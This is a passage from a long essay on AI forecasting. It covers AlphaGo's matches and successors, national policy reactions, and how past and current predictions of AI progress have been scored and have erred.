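In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human doing so at one in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this figure came from the network trained to imitate people, so AlphaGo's search had chosen the move despite that network's low estimate. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. That account may be too simple,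 since the professional An Younggil called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards, although Lee said he had never felt ahead.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which DeepMind also gave a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered badly, and by Hassabis's account at the time, its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several more moves before collapsing. A program that learns to judge positions can evidently misjudge one unlike those it learned from, and have no way to flag the error.

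Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, lost all three of his games to a later version, AlphaGo Master, on 23–27 May 2017. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so the half-point result isn't evidence that the game was close.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero left out

AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only from playing itself. It did not use AlphaGo's quick simulated games or hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it merged AlphaGo's two networks into one.

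In each position, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the team trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the game's eventual result. The improved network then guided a better search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48.

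A similar network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. Search still mattered a great deal. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, and its network had a rating of 3,055 without it.

AlphaZero dropped the features that applied only to Go, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero, given the rules of chess, was outplaying the champion chess program Stockfish within four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers objected to the match conditions, which included a small memory allowance for Stockfish. Even so, the match suggested that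 recognising kinds of position is a very good way to play chess. Hearst had thought this ability essential, though Deep Blue had largely managed without it.

### How far off the forecasts were

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank, or dan, a year, and that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if that pace continued.

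| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu of Deep Blue, 2007 | A champion-level machine within ten years | Right |
| Coulom, 2014 | Maybe ten years | Eight years too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | About a decade, if the trend continued | Seven or eight years too late |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, games researcher, January 2016 | Lee Sedol will win in March | Wrong |
| Lee Sedol, early 2016 | A landslide for himself | Wrong |

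The size of Bostrom's error depends on whether Lee or the top-ranked Ke counts as the world champion, since Go has no single title. Hsu's date was the most accurate, but he wrongly expected the winning program to use brute-force search. Schaeffer's mistake is the most instructive, because he had seen AlphaGo's results against Fan. He compared the program to a child prodigy who lacked experience, but did not allow for how much it could improve in five months.

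Bostrom had extrapolated from past results, a method that had worked very well for chess. It failed for Go because AlphaGo was much stronger than the trend predicted. The version that beat Lee had a rating of 3,739, about 1,800 points above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per dan and one dan a year, that gap equals nearly eight years of progress, which accounts for the whole error. The conversion is rough because the number of points per dan varies by level. Progress may also have been slowing before AlphaGo. Bostrom put the best program at 6 dan in 2012, and the highest rank that Silver and colleagues listed for any of AlphaGo's rivals in 2015 was still 6 dan.

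Accounts of how early AlphaGo succeeded have become slightly exaggerated. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had believed the feat to be "at least a decade away", and Hassabis now says it came ten years earlier than many experts thought possible. The forecasts from 2014 suggest it came about eight years early.

### Method, money and computing power

For the match with Fan, DeepMind ran AlphaGo on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Tests by Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo did not owe its victory to this much hardware. The large version won only 77 per cent of its games against AlphaGo on one machine, and going from 176 graphics chips to 280 added just 28 rating points. With a single graphics chip and two seconds a move, AlphaGo was still rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had five seconds a move.

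Training AlphaGo took 50 graphics chips about 29 days in all, or 35,000 chip-hours. A well-funded university laboratory could have paid for that, but few laboratories could also have paid for the staff and the earlier failed attempts. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, while Crazy Stone was largely one man's work. Google reportedly paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to a University of Alberta timeline.

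Computing power mattered more for AlphaGo's successors. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, these would have taken more than nine years to play one after another, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its practice games.

Most of the surprise in 2016 therefore came from the method, and from a company willing to put a large team on it. Forecasters in early 2014 had little chance to anticipate this, because separate groups at Edinburgh and DeepMind didn't publish networks that could predict expert moves until December of that year. AlphaGo beat Fan ten months later.

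### South Korea, China and the investors

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI research over five years. Samsung, LG and Hyundai were among the companies that would join a new research centre. President Park Geun-hye said the country was fortunate that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. Her words and the date leave little doubt that the match prompted the announcement, but it is less clear that the match led to new spending, because *Nature* reported that week that the sum might include funds already set aside for AI.

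China's State Council issued its national AI plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke's defeat. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and compared the plan to President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing.

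Some contemporary evidence supports this. In July 2017 The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government thought Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. But the State Council had already named AI as a priority in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Fan, and Chinese ministries published a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The six weeks between Ke's defeat and the national strategy were also very little time to draft one, and the authorities reportedly stopped Chinese broadcasters from showing Ke's games live, which doesn't fit the idea of a national awakening. Most likely, the match in Seoul gave more urgency to an existing policy, and the claim that Ke's defeat produced the plan seems to be later storytelling.

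AlphaGo's effect on private investment is even harder to isolate. The research firm CB Insights counted $15.2 billion of investment in AI start-ups in 2017, 141 per cent more than the year before, with China's share rising from 11 per cent to 48. DeepMind's staff costs roughly doubled that year, to about £200 million. However, the boom was already under way before AlphaGo made it visible to people outside the field. Companies had been competing for neural-network researchers since 2012, when such networks became much better at recognising images, and Google bought DeepMind two years before the match in Seoul.

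### What Go had to do with general intelligence

Go suits a learning program unusually well because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, every game ends in a clear result, and a program can practise millions of times without harming anyone. Few jobs share these features. The networks were also as narrow as Deep Blue. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained for chess cannot play Go well. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo to her students at Cornell, describes it as fairly standard methods combined at a very large scale, and agrees with the DeepMind engineer who called it "really a very, very simple program".

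Sceptics in 2016 could still point to poker, which Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* argued would be difficult for computers for a while. This was a better objection than naming another hard game, because poker players can't see each other's cards and AlphaGo's search assumed that nothing was hidden. Still, programs beat leading professionals at two-player poker in January 2017 and at six-player poker in 2019.

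Hassabis replied in March 2026, for the tenth anniversary, that AlphaGo's methods mattered more than its skill at Go. He calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also says AlphaGo influenced later Gemini models and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms.

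Dean accepts that AlphaProof builds on AlphaGo but doubts that AlphaEvolve does, or AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. She finds modest gains in other applications, such as about 4 per cent in compressing YouTube videos. Her narrower account of AlphaGo's influence is more convincing than Hassabis's, and he has an obvious interest in the broader one. In the clearest cases of influence, a computer can check the answer automatically, as a proof checker does for AlphaProof and as a program can do by applying the rules of Go. This influence is important because developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming problems. But those models first got their breadth from predicting human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. Someone who extrapolated from AlphaGo in 2017 would have been right to expect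 much more from machines, but would probably have overlooked the importance of learning from human text.

Hassabis thinks move 37 fell short of true invention, because that would require a system to create a game as deep as Go and not only a new strategy for playing it.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source successor to AlphaGo. He lost the first on 17 July (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*) but won the series on 21 July. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had already won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo in 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a ring of the bot's stones,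 and the bot failed to detect the danger. Like AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game, his wins showed that a program could be far stronger than people in ordinary play and still misjudge a position that a human beginner might understand.

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated", and now teaches at a South Korean university. In a lecture marking the tenth anniversary of his match against AlphaGo, reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), he said that AI is overwhelming within limited domains and that setting the direction is up to people. He also said that although anyone can now consult Go programs, they have widened the gap between the best professionals and the rest, because the best use them more effectively.

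## How accurate the predictions have been

Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion thirty years too early, and forecasters in 2014 predicted a Go champion about eight years too late. These few examples can't show whether predictions about AI usually err in one direction, so researchers have collected old predictions, asked people in the field the same questions every few years, and scored the answers.

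### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a clearly defined event, a date and a probability. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

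Good's 1965 forecast almost meets these requirements. He predicted an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. Although Good was a statistician, he gave no numerical probability, saying only that this was "more probable than not".

| What Good may have meant | His score, since nobody built the machine | His score if somebody had |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
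| 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On any of these readings, Good did worse than someone who said 50 per cent, though only slightly on the mildest one. A single result can't show that he was a poor forecaster, because events with a 60 per cent chance don't happen four times in ten.

Nobody can score Turing's lecture of about 1951 in this way, because he expected machines to take control "at some stage" and gave no date. Ulam's sentence about a singularity doesn't even define the event, so readers could disagree about whether it has happened. One could argue, for example, that the internet has already ended human affairs as people knew them in the 1950s.

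*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests extracting a narrower, testable claim. From Turing's lecture, one might take the claim that once machines match competent people at a task, they soon far surpass human ability. In chess, 14 years passed between Belle's rating of about 2250 and Kasparov's defeat. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only five months after beating the European champion. The claim was therefore more accurate for Go than for chess, but Turing was talking about thinking in general, so neither result shows whether he was right.

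Assessments of accuracy also depend on who makes them. Simon gave himself three out of four for predictions that most people would score much lower. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

### Collections of past predictions

Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972 and published the results the following year. Nearly three in five expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years. No such machine existed by about 2022, so their predictions were too early. The rest expected a longer wait and could still be right. Muehlhauser found no sign that Michie asked people how confident they were, so their answers have no Brier score.

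In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they wrote. If people say "about twenty years" in one decade and again several decades later, they are probably not basing the number on the field's progress. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs', and repeated this in their 2014 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged.

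Another weakness of the collection is that people choose whether to publish a prediction. If half of all researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 100, but the first group is four times as likely to write about it, then 80 per cent of published predictions will say 20 years. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who thought this bias was real and that optimists were also more likely to enter the field. A survey reduces the publication bias because it also reaches people who would never have published a date, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by optimists entering the field.

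The predictions are also less independent than one might expect from their number. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 per cent of the predictions in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Grace doubted the complaint that people always predict AI in twenty years. Muehlhauser thought a weaker version might be true, in which people who have no idea when something will happen choose a date 10 to 50 years away because an earlier date seems rash and a later one seems to require a specific obstacle. From a rough reading of Grace's chart, he estimated that the median forecast date had moved about a year later with each passing year.

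### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, first published in short form in 2014, on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of this by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the most-cited AI scientists who replied, the median date for an even chance was 2050, but some very distant dates raised the mean to 2072.

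Grace began a larger series of surveys in 2016 by writing to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median dates respondents gave for a 50% chance of each. The 2016 figures come from *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023), and the others from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

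| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation, and the predicted date for occupations shouldn't be later than the one for tasks. The question about occupations came at the end of a list of particular jobs, which may have made respondents think of practical difficulties. Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. Many of them specialized in fields like computer vision and had no particular reason to have thought about the question.

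A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. In 2016, people asked for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years away, while people asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30 per cent, according to Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Levermore also puts the main 2016 median at 2056, five years before Alexander's figure, probably because there are several ways to combine hundreds of individual answers into one date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines this problem for the 2023 survey.

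A fourth survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, followed in December 2024. In April and May 2026 a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave its views on artificial general intelligence. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

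The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that the system arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The experts therefore gave it roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. On the same assumption, they put the date for a 75 per cent chance at 2065, which is roughly a 60 per cent chance overall. An even chance overall falls between those dates, in about 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions.

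The experts were also predicting other people's opinions, because the system would count as having arrived once more than half the panel agreed that it had. An earlier question of this kind asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" (2025)* objected that the institute had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Even if everyone is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid progress", that doesn't mean rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance of happening.

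### Whether AlphaGo or ChatGPT moved expectations more

No large survey asked the same question before and after AlphaGo's match in Seoul in March 2016. The nearest comparison is between Müller and Bostrom's survey, which came before the match, and Grace's, which came a few months after. The median date was 2040–2050 in the first and 2061 in the second, but the two can't be used to measure AlphaGo's effect on expectations, because Grace asked different people about a much harder achievement, beating people at every task instead of matching a typical worker in most jobs.

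There is better evidence that ChatGPT changed expectations. OpenAI released it about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and researchers answered mostly identical questions in October 2023. In the fourteen months between the surveys, the predicted date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Over the previous six years, the date for every task had moved by only one year, and the date for every occupation had moved 26 years later.

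This doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. GPT-4 and the public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023 came in the same months, and there is no comparable group of researchers who missed the news to compare against. The sample also changed, because AI Impacts drew it from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Even the larger shift is smaller than the gap between the two wordings of the question in the same year.

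People who followed the subject closely seem to have changed their minds earlier. In one popular question on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, users predict when an AI will pass a Turing test, a school-leaving exam and a few other tests. According to Alexander, the community's forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI's GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google described its language model PaLM. It hardly changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report for Open Philanthropy estimating the computing power needed to match a brain, also moved her median from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, partly because GPT models were better than she had expected.

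Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that striking events often matter because they prompt people to think through arguments they already had. If so, a shift to earlier predicted dates after ChatGPT would reflect attention as well as new evidence. AlphaGo got attention from governments, and South Korea's spending plan followed within days. But the surveys support a much larger shift in researchers' predicted dates around ChatGPT than any that can be attributed to AlphaGo.

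### From too early to too late

In 2016 Grace also asked researchers about 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Levermore judged that ten had happened by early 2023, close to the nine or so that the researchers had expected. Their Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.33 expected from choosing probabilities at random. But giving every item the same 28 per cent chance, which also implies about nine achievements, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers did only slightly better than that, so they were good at judging the overall pace and less good at telling which tasks would come first.

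Alexander judged the 2016 survey similarly, finding six errors in each direction, but judged the 2022 survey much more harshly. Nine achievements had come earlier than its respondents' median dates, and none had come later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early. ChatGPT accounted for five of the achievements, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that a program would win at top-level poker in 2027, though one had already done so in 2019.

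The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in June 2023, when no achievement could have been late yet. Nine early arrivals is still a lot. Alexander explains that people gave the same sort of answer in both surveys, "a few years" for things that sounded moderately hard. Their median dates moved about three years later in the six years between the surveys. This habit didn't hurt their accuracy in 2016, when many of these things were a few years away, but by 2022 several had already happened or were about to.

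Forecasters still made errors when they could win prizes. Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the questions about growth had little to do with AI, since one measure covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Overall, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely, and less accurate than Metaculus forecasts usually are on questions of this type.

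Since then, the largest misses have been in mathematics, and all in the same direction.

| Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | New theorems good enough for top journals by 2066 | Done by 2026 |
| Researchers, 2022 | The same, by 2037 | Done by 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Done in July 2025 |
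| Researchers, December 2024 | A famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, solved in about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad question was 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Experts gave the outcome an 8.6 per cent chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) and scored 0.84.

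The Millennium problem was Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Todd, a writer on AI, had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did better in 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported a median forecast of 60 per cent for AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. That forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, though the score doesn't reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline. The experts disagreed widely: according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),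 a quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent.

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

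Todd attributed his errors partly to linear thinking. If a model's score rises from 2 per cent to 4, a linear forecast gives 6, 8 and 10 per cent next, but a score that is doubling would reach 8, 16 and 32. He had also thought that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate, and had often picked a number halfway between the two trends.

The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 went out of date almost as quickly. In one question, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

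Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they revised that estimate to roughly 75 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 with an actual score of 40.7, but the same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

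### Whether to discount present forecasts

Simon, Minsky, Good and most of Michie's respondents named dates that passed without the machines they expected. These misses give some support to the common argument that today's predicted dates should be moved later because AI researchers were too optimistic for decades.

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of when it will arrive can only fail by being too early, so the failures so far can't show whether forecasters as a group lean towards optimism. Suppose ten people in 1970 had each chosen a different date, at ten-year intervals from 1980 to 2070. By 2026, five of them would have been proved too early. If human-level AI then arrived in 2030, four of the others would prove too late.

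By Levermore's scoring, if the researchers in 2016 had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, their Brier score would have worsened from 0.19 to about 0.27. Expecting everything sooner by the same factor would have worsened it nearly as much. Discounting the forecasts made in 2022 and later would have increased most of the errors in mathematics and on benchmarks.

Most of the famous early promises came from a few enthusiasts when the field had little money. Muehlhauser cites Stuart Russell's mid-2010s view that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. If progress depends on money and computing power, the pace of the 1960s is a poor guide to the present. Alexander adds that many forecasters already know about the old failures and allow for them, so a reader who discounts their forecasts further may be correcting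 for the same mistake twice. He had seen people on both sides assume that only their opponents were biased.

The case for discounting a forecast is stronger when it covers the whole economy. The recent surprises mostly involve tests with clear answers, and Prieto's forecasters were, if anything, slightly too optimistic about economic indicators. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that, as most forecasters expected, it has not yet had large effects on total output or employment. A system can solve a famous problem in mathematics and still be unable to do every part of an accountant's job. The surveys' headline dates are for that broader kind of ability, and nobody can yet say whether they are too early or too late.

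A forecaster's own record is a better guide to adjusting their predictions than the history of the field. If progress continues at three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, something the scenario places two years ahead will take about two years and eight months. The same correction would make a typical superforecaster's recent predictions less accurate, because they already underestimated the pace of progress.

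Past predictions have erred in both directions, which is a better argument for wider ranges than for later dates. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the right answer. Many gave ranges so narrow that, on one question about programming contests, at most half could be right whatever happened. In 2016, Muehlhauser was only 70 per cent sure of his range for the arrival of human-level AI, even though it ran from 10 to 120 years.
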